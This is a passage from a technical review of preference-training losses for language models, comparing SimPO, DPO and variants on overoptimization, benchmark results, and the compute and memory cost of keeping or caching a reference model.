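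$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the average of $-\log\pi(y|x)$ over the model's own responses. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses, and α sets the size of the bonus. The best model is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}r(x,y)\Big)$$

DPO's solution has the same form, multiplied by the reference model's probability. The remaining steps are the same as for DPO. $Z(x)$ again cancels, which leaves

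$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Liu and colleagues had already connected this loss to entropy. Çağatan and Akgün extend the result to SimPO by subtracting γ and replacing α with β/|y|, which turns the totals into averages.

The replacement causes a problem, because $Z(x)$ cancels only if α is the same for both responses. An objective that already weights the entropy bonus by 1/|y| avoids this problem, but its exact solution adds $\beta(1/|y_w|-1/|y_l|)$ to the argument of σ. For responses of 100 and 200 tokens and β = 2, this term is 0.01, so the derivation is nearly right. The margin γ doesn't follow from the objective. Çağatan and Akgün add it separately, following the work that introduced IPO.

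For online training, they use the length-weighted form of the reward:

$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the score from a separately trained reward model. The average log-probability is subtracted, so predictable text gets less reward, whereas the confidence rewards above favored it. This should discourage loops. It also means the experiment tests SimPO's underlying objective rather than its loss.

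### Entropy gave no protection online

Çağatan and Akgün trained open research models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize forum posts. Their algorithm, RLOO, samples several summaries of each post and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. GPT-4o-mini then judged the trained models' summaries against those in the dataset. At 1 billion parameters, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model won 30% to 35% of these comparisons.

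The table shows the results for the two smaller models. "Overoptimized" means that training pushed the reward too far and the summaries got worse.

| Model | Added to the reward | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | KL penalty | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | win rate of 50% to 55% when well tuned |
| 1B | entropy bonus | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | entropy bonus | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable, with reasonably strong win rates |
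| 1B | nothing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | strong results |
| 2.8B | entropy bonus | 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | overoptimized at every coefficient; none beat the SFT model |

The smaller model did well at the low learning rate even without an entropy bonus, so the result can't be attributed to the bonus. On the larger model, the bonus failed at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one at which the KL penalty worked.

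The entropy bonus also grew during the runs that went wrong, while it shrank or stayed level in the good runs. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy made the overoptimization worse, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this, because drifting into strange text may itself make a model's next-token predictions less certain.

They attribute the difference to how each term responds as the model drifts. Suppose the model starts writing 40-token summaries with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token under its own distribution and −3.5 under the SFT model's. With their coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 40 × 2.0 = 4 from the reward. This penalty grows as the text becomes less likely under the SFT model, which pulls the model back. The entropy bonus with the same coefficient adds 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, regardless of how likely the summaries are under the SFT model.

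The comparison was also uneven because the KL penalty sums over tokens while the entropy bonus averages over them, making the bonus a much smaller part of the reward. Even at 0.5, the largest coefficient tested, the bonus would add only 0.75 in this example. A larger bonus would have had more influence, but it would have pushed the model toward randomness rather than back toward its starting point.

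KL divergence from the starting model did not explain which runs failed. With the entropy bonus, it grew steadily in both models and ended at almost the same value, yet only the 2.8-billion-parameter model became overoptimized. Under a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence rose early and then grew very slowly. Çağatan and Akgün compared two runs that differed only in the penalty's coefficient. One performed well and the other became overoptimized.

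Çağatan and Akgün also checked whether the training updates were too large. The KL divergence between successive versions of the model kept increasing in the entropy runs but stayed stable in the KL-penalized runs, even in the one that became overoptimized. RLOO clips its updates to limit how much each one can change the probability of a token. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they tightened this limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, at the lowest learning rate, and the model still became overoptimized.

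### Reversing the sign

Since entropy rose in the failed runs, Çağatan and Akgün tried penalizing it. The reward becomes

$$r_\phi(x,y)+\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y)$$

This adds SimPO's own reward to the score from the reward model. Training on the 1-billion-parameter model was stable at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a rate at which every run with an entropy bonus had failed. The best coefficient, 0.05, gave a win rate competitive with the KL penalty's and kept the divergence bounded. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak, and the model stopped improving at 0.2 or more.

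On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient gave a stable improvement over the SFT model. With coefficients below 0.05 the model stopped improving, and from 0.1 upward it eventually became overoptimized. On the smaller model, larger coefficients had the opposite effect and made training more cautious. Because its effect differed between the two models, the term is a poor substitute for a reference model.

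The 2.8-billion-parameter model's overoptimization at the larger coefficients could have come from exploiting either its own likelihood or the reward model's score. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

All these results come from one task, with summaries of at most 53 tokens and models that are small by current standards. The study covers more than 40 configurations but uses only one random seed for each. A single failed run could be bad luck, but it is unlikely that every entropy run on the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed by chance.

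### Does offline training need a reference model?

Çağatan and Akgün also trained the 1-billion-parameter model with the ordinary SimPO loss on fixed summary pairs. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO, SimPO overoptimized at all five margins they tried, from 0 to 2. The log-probabilities of the responses fell sharply, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did much better.

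SimPO failed here even with γ = 0, so the margin can't be the only cause, but length normalization or the missing reference model could still explain the failure. A learning rate that works well for DPO may therefore not suit SimPO, just as a good β for DPO may not. Çağatan and Akgün describe a low learning rate as itself a kind of anchor.

Overall, they think offline training doesn't need a reference model to avoid overoptimization, and that having one isn't enough to prevent it. As evidence that it isn't needed, they cite the original SimPO paper, where SimPO did about as well as DPO even with γ = 0. They add that larger models on harder tasks seem less prone to overoptimization than a small model writing summaries.

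They also looked at how much the reference model contributes to DPO. During DPO training on the summary pairs, the reference model's average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range. They suggest that a constant margin could therefore serve much the same purpose. But they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. If the gaps in a batch of 64 pairs have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the batch average has a standard deviation of only about 1.25 nats. DPO's margin is useful mainly because it differs from pair to pair, so a steady average doesn't show that a constant can replace it.

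The evidence that a reference model isn't enough to prevent overoptimization is stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers DPO and IPO, which both keep the reference model. According to Çağatan and Akgün's summary, quality can begin to fall before the first pass through the data is complete. IPO, whose squared-error loss is meant to prevent overfitting, gets worse at larger KL divergences in much the same way as DPO and RLHF. The missing reference model may therefore not be the cause of every case of overoptimization under SimPO.

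A stronger anchor might do better, as Huang and colleagues argue for χPO, but Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce χPO's results.

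## What can replace the reference model, and what do model builders choose?

Developers who drop the reference model can limit drift in other ways, such as adding an SFT term to the loss or changing how the reward depends on probability. Others keep a reference model but replace the frozen starting model with a better one, or ignore the reference on some preference pairs.

### Adding an SFT term

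Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the pairs that the stronger reward model had labeled.

| | Starting model | SimPO | SimPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| GSM8K | 68.69 | 55.65 | 64.06 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.66 | 63.86 | 60.52 |
| ARC | 61.01 | 66.64 | 63.82 |
| HellaSwag | 78.57 | 78.97 | 78.82 |
| MMLU | 67.06 | 66.51 | 66.74 |

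The SFT term recovered 8.4 of the 13.0 points that SimPO had lost on GSM8K, but it also removed 12.3 of the 27.7 points SimPO had gained in chat and half of its gain on ARC. Every score in the table moved back toward the starting model's, so the term seems to work largely by making the model change less. The data may contribute to this, because the starting model wrote all the responses in the pairs, and raising the probability of the chosen ones keeps the model close to text it already produced. With pairs from other models, the same term would pull it toward those models' style.

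How much the SFT term hurts chat probably depends on its weight in the loss, and Meng and colleagues report only one version. Yuan and colleagues tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 with DPO on Llama-3-Base. At 0.5, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The best weight for chat was 0.03, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 score slightly, from 24.3% to 26.1%. A small SFT term therefore needn't hurt chat, but Yuan and colleagues don't report whether one that small protects math.

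ORPO does better in chat without its SFT term if the model has already had a separate SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. After the SFT stage, ORPO scored 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 without the term and 13.4% with it. The original one-stage version scored 14.8%, and DPO scored 23.4%. This supports their suspicion that the term is redundant after SFT, at least for chat. The SimPO experiment also found the largest drop in chat.

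They then tuned eight losses over the same range of learning rates, and gave ORPO a scaling constant β like DPO's. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% with SimPO, 20.9% with ORPO, 19.1% with IPO and 19.0% with DPO, each with an uncertainty of about two points. Four other losses, which score each response separately instead of comparing the two responses in a pair, scored 13.5% to 17.3%, although three of them keep the reference model. In math tests with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, neither rewards based on a reference model nor rewards based on ORPO's odds did consistently better.

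The reference model seemed to help when the SFT stage was very short. When SFT used only 1% to 5% of the UltraChat dataset (about 2,000 to 10,000 conversations), DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

### Translation and over-rejection

Translation is a hard case for preference training because a good translation and a slightly worse one often share most of their words. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) built X-ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model that translates between English and 49 other languages. For preference training, they used human translations as the chosen responses and the SFT model's own translations as the rejected ones. For widely used languages, they added pairs in which GPT-4o had revised the model's translation.

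The comparison covered several losses and six languages, including Finnish, Korean and Chinese. The table shows the results for translation from English. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and COMET-22 is a trained model that scores translation quality.

| Training | Reference model | SFT term | BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | | 26.5 | 90.1 |
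| DPO | yes | no | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | yes | yes | 23.5 | 90.2 |
| SimPO | no | no | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| SimPO with an SFT term | no | yes | 23.3 | 89.7 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 23.0 | 85.8 |
| CPO | no | yes | 22.2 | 90.2 |
| ARPO | no | yes | 27.8 | 90.6 |

DPO and SimPO both ruined the model, and adding an SFT term restored most of its quality. The DPO result is more informative because Xu, Murray and colleagues report using β = 0.1 in all their experiments, which is an ordinary value for DPO. If they also used it for SimPO, almost nothing restrained the model in that run, as in the other SimPO runs that failed at this value.

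Low-rank adapters did not prevent collapse in these runs. During preference training, the researchers froze the base model and trained only added matrices, which together had about 15% as many parameters, but plain SimPO still reduced the BLEU score to zero.

CPO kept its COMET-22 score but lost 4.3 points of BLEU, which suggests that its translations were still accurate but worded differently. Xu, Murray and colleagues call this over-rejection. Lowering the probability of the rejected translation also lowers the probability of the many words it shares with the chosen one, and the model moves away from the style of both. They found that most of the new wording was harmless, but that large shifts in style could introduce errors.

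They also argue that when two translations are very similar, their rewards are nearly equal, so the loss is nearly constant and the model can't learn to tell them apart. This is a weaker explanation than over-rejection, because a pair with equal rewards still has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, so the model continues to train on it.

Their remedy, adaptive-rejection preference optimization (ARPO), multiplies the rejected response's reward in the CPO loss by a factor τ between 0 and 1:

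$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\tau\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\Big)-\ell_\theta(y_w),\qquad \tau=\min\Big(e^{\eta\,|\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)|}-1,\;1\Big)$$

With η = 1.5, the ARPO paper's setting, τ reaches 1 when the two average log-probabilities differ by 0.46 nats, and the loss then equals CPO's. Suppose both translations have 40 tokens, with averages of −1.0 for the chosen one and −1.1 for the rejected one. Then τ is 0.16. With β = 0.1, CPO's preference term pushes the chosen translation up and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.040 each. If we treat τ as a constant, ARPO's preference term pushes the chosen translation up with a strength of 0.096 and the rejected one down with only 0.016. ARPO is therefore closer to plain imitation of the chosen translation when the two averages are similar.

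ARPO was the only loss in the comparison that raised BLEU above the SFT model's score. Its weakness is that τ compares only probabilities, so two completely different translations with the same average log-probability count as identical, and the loss then barely penalizes the rejected one. ARPO also gained only 0.5 COMET-22 points over SFT alone.

### Changing the shape of the reward

SimPO's reward is proportional to the average log-probability. In AlphaPO, Gupta and colleagues replace it with a family of functions that a constant α controls:

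$$r_\alpha(y)=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big(1-\bar p^{\,-\alpha}\Big),\qquad \bar p=e^{\bar\ell_\theta(y)}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the response's typical per-token probability. As α approaches zero, the formula becomes SimPO's reward. At α = −1, the reward rises linearly with $\bar p$. At α = 1, it depends on $1/\bar p$ and drops steeply for unlikely responses.

Endings A and B from the earlier example have the same loss under SimPO, even though both responses become less likely in ending B. The shape can make their losses differ. The table gives the loss with β = 2 and γ = 1.

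| | α = −1 | α = 0 (SimPO) | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Ending B | 1.16 | 0.44 | 0.00001 |

A negative α favors ending A, where the chosen response stays likely, and a positive α favors ending B. But a positive α also makes the weight on a pair fall sooner as the chosen response's lead grows. If the chosen response stays at −0.8, SimPO's weight on the pair falls to 0.1 at a lead of 1.6 nats per token, compared with 0.54 at α = 1. A positive α can therefore either increase or limit likelihood displacement, depending on which effect is stronger. Gupta and colleagues also find that the size of the gradient doesn't consistently rise or fall with α.

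On AlpacaEval 2, AlphaPO reports relative improvements of 7% to 10% over SimPO and 15% to 50% over DPO for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For Gemma 2, it was only competitive. It also adds a fourth setting to tune, α, alongside the learning rate, β and γ. An earlier method, f-DPO, used the same family of reward shapes with a reference model and without length normalization, and no value of α improved on ordinary DPO.

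*SimPER* (2025) instead removes settings, using no β, margin or reference model. Its loss raises the typical per-token probability $\bar p$ of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This is the straight-line reward without the logistic function. The push on a response is proportional to $\bar p$, so it weakens as a rejected response becomes less likely.

SimPER scored 33.0% on GSM8K with Mistral-Base, although it has no SFT term. In the SimPO paper, the same starting model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 22.2% after SimPO. The two papers' scores are probably comparable, since both report the same score for DPO. However, Mistral-Base gave the most erratic GSM8K results of the four models in the SimPO paper, so this is weak evidence that the shape of the reward alone can preserve math ability.

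### Using an already trained model as the reference

Pan and colleagues go back to DPO but change the reference model. Their method, Pre-DPO, has three steps:

1. Train the starting model with DPO or SimPO.
2. Freeze the result and make it the reference model, which they call the guide.
3. Return to the original starting model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guide as the reference.

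Ordinary DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, but in Pre-DPO the weights differ from the first step. Suppose the first round of training shifted one pair's gap by 20 nats toward the chosen response and another's by 20 nats toward the rejected one. With β = 0.05, the second round starts with a weight of 0.73 on the first pair and 0.27 on the second. The lower weight helps if the second pair is mislabeled, but if the pair is simply difficult, the model trains less on an example it needs to train on more.

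The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, after SFT | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 52.2 |
| Pre-DPO with a DPO guide | 12.5 | 39.3 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| SimPO | 13.1 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 51.7 |
| Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide | 18.1 | 35.0 | 37.2 | 54.6 |

The second round improved on the guide in all eight cases, by an average of 2.5 points, but it requires a full extra round of training. Pan and colleagues checked whether the extra training alone explains the gain by running DPO for two passes on the two Llama models. The models scored 11.0% and 35.2%, compared with 12.5% and 39.3% under Pre-DPO with the same amount of computation. They didn't run the same check for SimPO.

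Another test split the pairs in half and compared guides trained on each half. On one half, the guide trained on those same pairs raised the score from 11.6% to 13.9%, and the guide trained on the other half raised it to 12.9%. On the second half, neither guide changed the score by more than 0.2 points. The benefit therefore varied even between random halves of one dataset.

Pre-DPO's reference model doesn't tie the trained model to its starting point, because the first round of training has already moved the reference model away from that point. If the reference model lost math skills in that round, the second round may well repeat the loss. Pan and colleagues tested only chat performance, so their results don't show whether this happens.

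### Ignoring the reference when it disagrees with the label

Yuan and colleagues keep the reference model for some pairs and ignore it for others. They start from a mismatch that Meng and colleagues described, in which DPO's reward ranks a pair correctly while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. DPO then weakens the training signal on that pair too early, which Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction.

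They call a pair pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected response a higher total log-probability than the chosen one. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, treats the reference model's gap as zero on those pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]-\beta\max\big(0,\;\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

Hybrid-DPO is also called HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name. In the first section's worked pair, training cut the rejected response's lead from 10 nats to 5. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, although the model still favors the rejected response. Hybrid-DPO's weight at that point is 0.62.

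This change raised Llama-3-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3% to 28.8% with the ordinary SFT model as the reference. The main experiments also add a constant margin of 10 nats and use a reference model already trained with SimPO. Each cell in the table gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, followed by the change in GSM8K score from the starting model.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
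|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 / −3.1 | 35.1 / −2.5 | 24.3 / +4.4 | 40.9 / −1.3 |
| SimPO | 27.3 / +0.4 | 38.4 / −4.3 | 30.7 / +0.1 | 46.0 / −3.5 |
| Hybrid-DPO | 32.8 / −2.8 | 38.9 / −3.5 | 34.7 / −0.6 | 49.5 / −4.5 |

Hybrid-DPO had the best chat score on all four models, but much of its lead came from using a SimPO-trained model as the reference. When Yuan and colleagues put the SFT model back as the reference and kept the margin, the two Llama models scored 29.3% and 45.3%, slightly below SimPO. The full method therefore requires reference-free training first, then a second round of training.

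Yuan and colleagues' scores give little support to their claim, taken from earlier papers, that reference-free training is less robust. SimPO's average across six tests of knowledge and reasoning ranged from 1.9 points below DPO's to 0.4 above. On GSM8K, Hybrid-DPO lost an average of 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 for SimPO and 0.6 for DPO, so using the reference model on selected pairs didn't preserve math performance. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

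Another weakness of Hybrid-DPO is that it compares total log-probabilities, so it counts many pairs as pessimistic just because the chosen response is longer. This pushes the model toward longer responses, much as SimPO does without length normalization. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were pessimistic even for the SimPO-trained reference, but they don't separate the effect of length. On Mistral-Instruct, the win rate was 47.9% before correction for length and 38.9% after, which suggests that the answers had become long.

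The Hybrid-DPO paper acknowledges that wrong labels are also a problem. If the reference model prefers the rejected response because the label is wrong, DPO's anchor to the reference model reduces the effect of the error, and Hybrid-DPO removes that protection.

TR-DPO instead updates the reference model during training so that it follows the trained model. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, TR-DPO beat DPO on all four models. It beat SimPO by about a point on the two Llama models but trailed it on the two Mistral models.

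### Why Tülu 3 used length-normalized DPO

*Tulu 3* describes how the model's developers compared several losses before choosing one. They trained an early SFT version of the model on UltraFeedback with each loss and averaged its scores over their set of benchmarks.

| Loss | β | γ | Passes | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | | | | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.8 |
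| SimPO | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 57.3 |

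Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT model, so the model builders tuned it further and used it for the released models. Two runs with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, scored 54.5 and 55.5.

The comparison was uneven, with six runs for length-normalized DPO, two for SimPO and one for DPO. Only two of the six length-normalized DPO runs beat the SFT model, and the one with β = 2 had the worst score in the table, below both SimPO runs.

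Even with the reference model, the settings had a large effect on the score. Over three passes at the higher learning rate, raising β from 2 to 15 added 8.9 points. Training must widen a pair's gap by 1.1 nats per token before the pair's weight falls to 0.1 at β = 2, but by only 0.15 at β = 15. At β = 5, training for one pass instead of three added 3.9 points.

In the closest match between the two methods, length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model, scored 4.4 points higher than SimPO. Both runs made one pass over the data at the same learning rate. SimPO with β = 10 and γ = 3 stops training on a pair once the preferred response leads by about 0.52 nats per token, and length-normalized DPO with β = 5 stops after widening the gap by 0.44. SimPO used batches four times as large and so took only a quarter as many steps, but it still ended below the SFT model. However, each result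 comes from a single run, and SimPO's constant margin is another difference between the methods.

SimPO doesn't always harm this model, since it raised the released SFT version's average by 5.2 points in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the learning rate mattered about as much as the choice of loss had in the smaller comparison. On the final mix of preference data, the model scored 74.35 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.14 with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. On an earlier mix, the higher rate was better.

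Tülu 3's developers also used a reference model in the last stage of training, where reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that a program can check. A weaker KL penalty let the model move further from its starting point and typically lowered its average score, though in one set of runs the model that moved furthest had the best average.

Djuhera and colleagues also used Tülu 3's loss, with β = 5, in most of their runs, including runs on the SFT versions of SmolLM3 and Apertus. Those runs don't show what the models' own developers used. However, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalization to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, another chat test. The paper notes that dividing by length also weakens β, so the weaker β may explain the drop.

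### Other released models

Many developers of open models have used DPO. Pan and colleagues list DeepSeek LLM, Mixtral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni among the examples. Meta and the TeleChat developers used DPO with its reference model and an SFT term, which is a common substitute for the reference model.

Some released models used losses without a reference, including the final version of X-ALMA, which used ARPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that LG trained EXAONE Deep on 20,000 preference examples with a method by Xiao and colleagues, probably SimPER. LG used far more examples for SFT, 1.6 million, and the small size of the preference stage would limit how far the model could drift. The survey also notes that LG gave no details of how much preference training improved performance, so the model's good results can't be credited to the choice of loss.

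The best public test of a SimPO model with human users is still Chatbot Arena, where Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO rose from 36th to 25th place in 2024 and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues had used only automated scores during development, so they submitted the model to see whether people preferred it too. Their DPO version, which they didn't submit, had scored almost the same on Arena-Hard (58.9%, against 59.1% for the SimPO model).

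## How much compute and memory does dropping the reference save once its outputs can be stored?

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, once with SimPO and once with a plain implementation of DPO. SimPO took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), which builds on the SimPO code, reports peak memory use of 77 GB per GPU for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO in that setting.

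In a footnote, Meng and colleagues add that DPO can use as little memory as SimPO if developers run the reference model separately from training, but they wrote in 2024 that this was "not standard practice". Storing the reference model's outputs and reusing them also saves computation when training makes several passes over the data.

### Where the 20% comes from

For a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 4N more, so training takes about 6N per token. The reference model never changes, so it needs only a forward pass, which adds 2N. Plain DPO therefore takes about 8N per token, and a loss without a reference model takes about 6N, which is 25% less.

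Many developers save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Recomputation adds 2N to both methods, so the totals become 10N and 8N, and the saving falls to 20%. That matches the measured figure, although this count leaves out communication between GPUs, which also adds to run time.

By this count, DPO needs at most a third more processing time when training updates all the weights, whereas Xu and colleagues objected, when they introduced CPO, that it needs twice as much. Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs two forward passes per batch instead of four, because DPO runs two models on two responses each. But most of the computation is in the backward passes, which both methods need.

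### Why the memory saving is smaller

Training with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weights and the gradient take 2 bytes each, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that comes to 128 GB. The reference model needs only its weights, which take 16 GB, so removing it lowers the total from 144 GB to 128 GB, or by 11%.

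Training software usually shards this data (splits it across the GPUs). With eight GPUs, each would hold 16 GB for training and 2 GB for the reference model.

The measured difference was 8 GB per GPU, more than a 2 GB shard but less than a full 16 GB copy. Neither paper breaks the figure down. Temporary data from the reference model's forward pass may account for some of it.

Peak memory is also a loose measure of a method's efficiency. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* reports that its reference-free method also peaked at 69 GB per GPU, but on four A100s instead of eight H100s. With full sharding, halving the number of GPUs would add 16 GB of weights and optimizer data to each one, so something else, perhaps the batch size, must have offset the increase.

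Mixture-of-experts models change the balance between memory and compute because they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion per token, a second copy takes 200 GB of memory, but its forward pass needs no more compute than that of an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model. Keeping the reference model out of memory therefore matters more than avoiding its computation.

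### Storing two numbers per pair

Storing the reference model's outputs takes four steps:

1. Run the starting model once over every chosen and rejected response, without computing gradients.
2. Add up the token log-probabilities of each response and save the two totals with the pair.
3. Remove the reference model from memory.
4. Train as usual, reading the saved totals wherever the DPO loss needs the reference model's log-probabilities.

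Storing the reference model's outputs doesn't change the DPO loss, which needs only the difference between the reference's total log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Saving both totals also lets developers track the implicit reward of each response or add DPO-Positive's penalty.

At 4 bytes per number, the totals for 60,000 pairs take about 0.5 MB. *Reference logprobs cache (DPO)*, published by the Hugging Face user camilablank, contains the totals for 259,922 pairs under a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They take about 2 MB, while the model's weights take 14 GB.

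The amount of compute saved by storing the reference model's outputs depends on the number of passes through the data, E. Per token of data, plain DPO uses 8NE of compute, DPO with stored outputs uses (6E + 2)N, and a reference-free method uses 6NE.

| | One pass | Three passes | Three passes, with recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 8N | 24N | 30N |
| DPO with stored outputs | 8N | 20N | 26N |
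| No reference model | 6N | 18N | 24N |

With one pass over the training data, storing the reference model's outputs removes DPO's extra memory use but saves no computation, because the reference model still has to score every response once. Meng and colleagues used one pass in their main experiments after finding that it generally worked best for all the methods. With three passes, DPO with stored outputs needs 11% more computation than a reference-free method, compared with 33% more for plain DPO.

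Storing the reference model's outputs saves more when developers train several times on the same pairs, as they do when searching for good settings. The stored totals don't depend on the learning rate or β, so every run can share them. Ten one-pass runs take 80N of computation with plain DPO, 62N with shared totals and 60N without a reference model. With shared totals, the reference model therefore adds only about 3% to the computation.

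### What current training software does

TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, can store the reference model's outputs but doesn't by default. Its documentation, *DPO Trainer*, also lists three passes and recomputation as defaults. These settings correspond to 30N in the table above. Storing the outputs would reduce compute to 26N, a saving of 13%, and dropping the reference model as well would save another 8%.

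Tülu 3's training code scores the dataset with the reference model, stores the outputs, and then removes the model from memory. Its documentation, Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, explains that users have to wait for this scoring to finish before they see any training losses. The same program can reproduce the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model and two OLMo 2 models, and its default loss is length-normalized DPO. Tülu 3's recipe can therefore keep the reference in the loss without keeping a second model in memory during training.

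Training starts from the reference model's weights, so the program doesn't need to load a second copy even for the scoring pass. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes code that scores the data with the initial model before the first update.

Version 0.2.1 of NVIDIA's NeMo RL library instead uses a function, shown in *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo*, that adds the reference log-probabilities to each batch as it loads. This keeps the scoring out of the training step, but a second pass through the data would repeat it.

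Leaving the reference model out of a program's inputs doesn't always remove it from training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of SimPO that runs TRL's DPO trainer with no reference model and a loss called "simpo". The current documentation lists no such loss for that trainer, and when the user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the starting model as the reference. The trainer does have a "sigmoid_norm" option, which Hugging Face credits to the SimPO researchers, but this normalizes DPO's loss by length and still uses a reference model. Choosing it therefore doesn't save the compute and memory that a reference model requires.

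### When storage fails

Stored totals are valid only for the exact responses the reference model scored. If the current model writes new responses in each round of training, the reference model has to score those too. Developers can still score a whole round before training on it, but storing the total for a response they use only once saves no computation. Song and colleagues' HyPO penalty has this problem because it uses samples from the current model, which don't exist before training starts.

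Stored totals also go out of date if the reference model changes during training, as in TR-DPO. By default, TRL's version replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% of the current model's weights and 40% of the old reference's. TRL doesn't support combining this option with stored totals. Pre-DPO avoids the problem because its reference model stays fixed during the second round.

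Changing how long responses are truncated can corrupt the loss without causing an error. Suppose the stored total log-probability for a 1,500-token response is −1,500, and a later run keeps only the first 1,000 tokens. At the start of training, the model gives the shortened response a total of −1,000, so the log-ratio comes out as 500 nats when it should be zero. With β = 0.1, that shifts the argument of DPO's σ by 50. If the chosen response was shortened, the pair's weight is almost zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. If the rejected response was shortened, the weight stays close to 1 however much the model improves.

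A new tokenizer or chat template can cause the same kind of error, because either can change the tokens in a response. Fireworks AI, which offers model training as a service, therefore advises users to recompute the totals whenever the starting model changes. Ai2's program names each stored file after a code computed from the model, the data and the relevant settings. If any of these changes, the program looks for a different file instead of reusing the old one, as camilablank explains.

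TRL's storage option also doesn't work with streamed datasets, which the program reads piece by piece.

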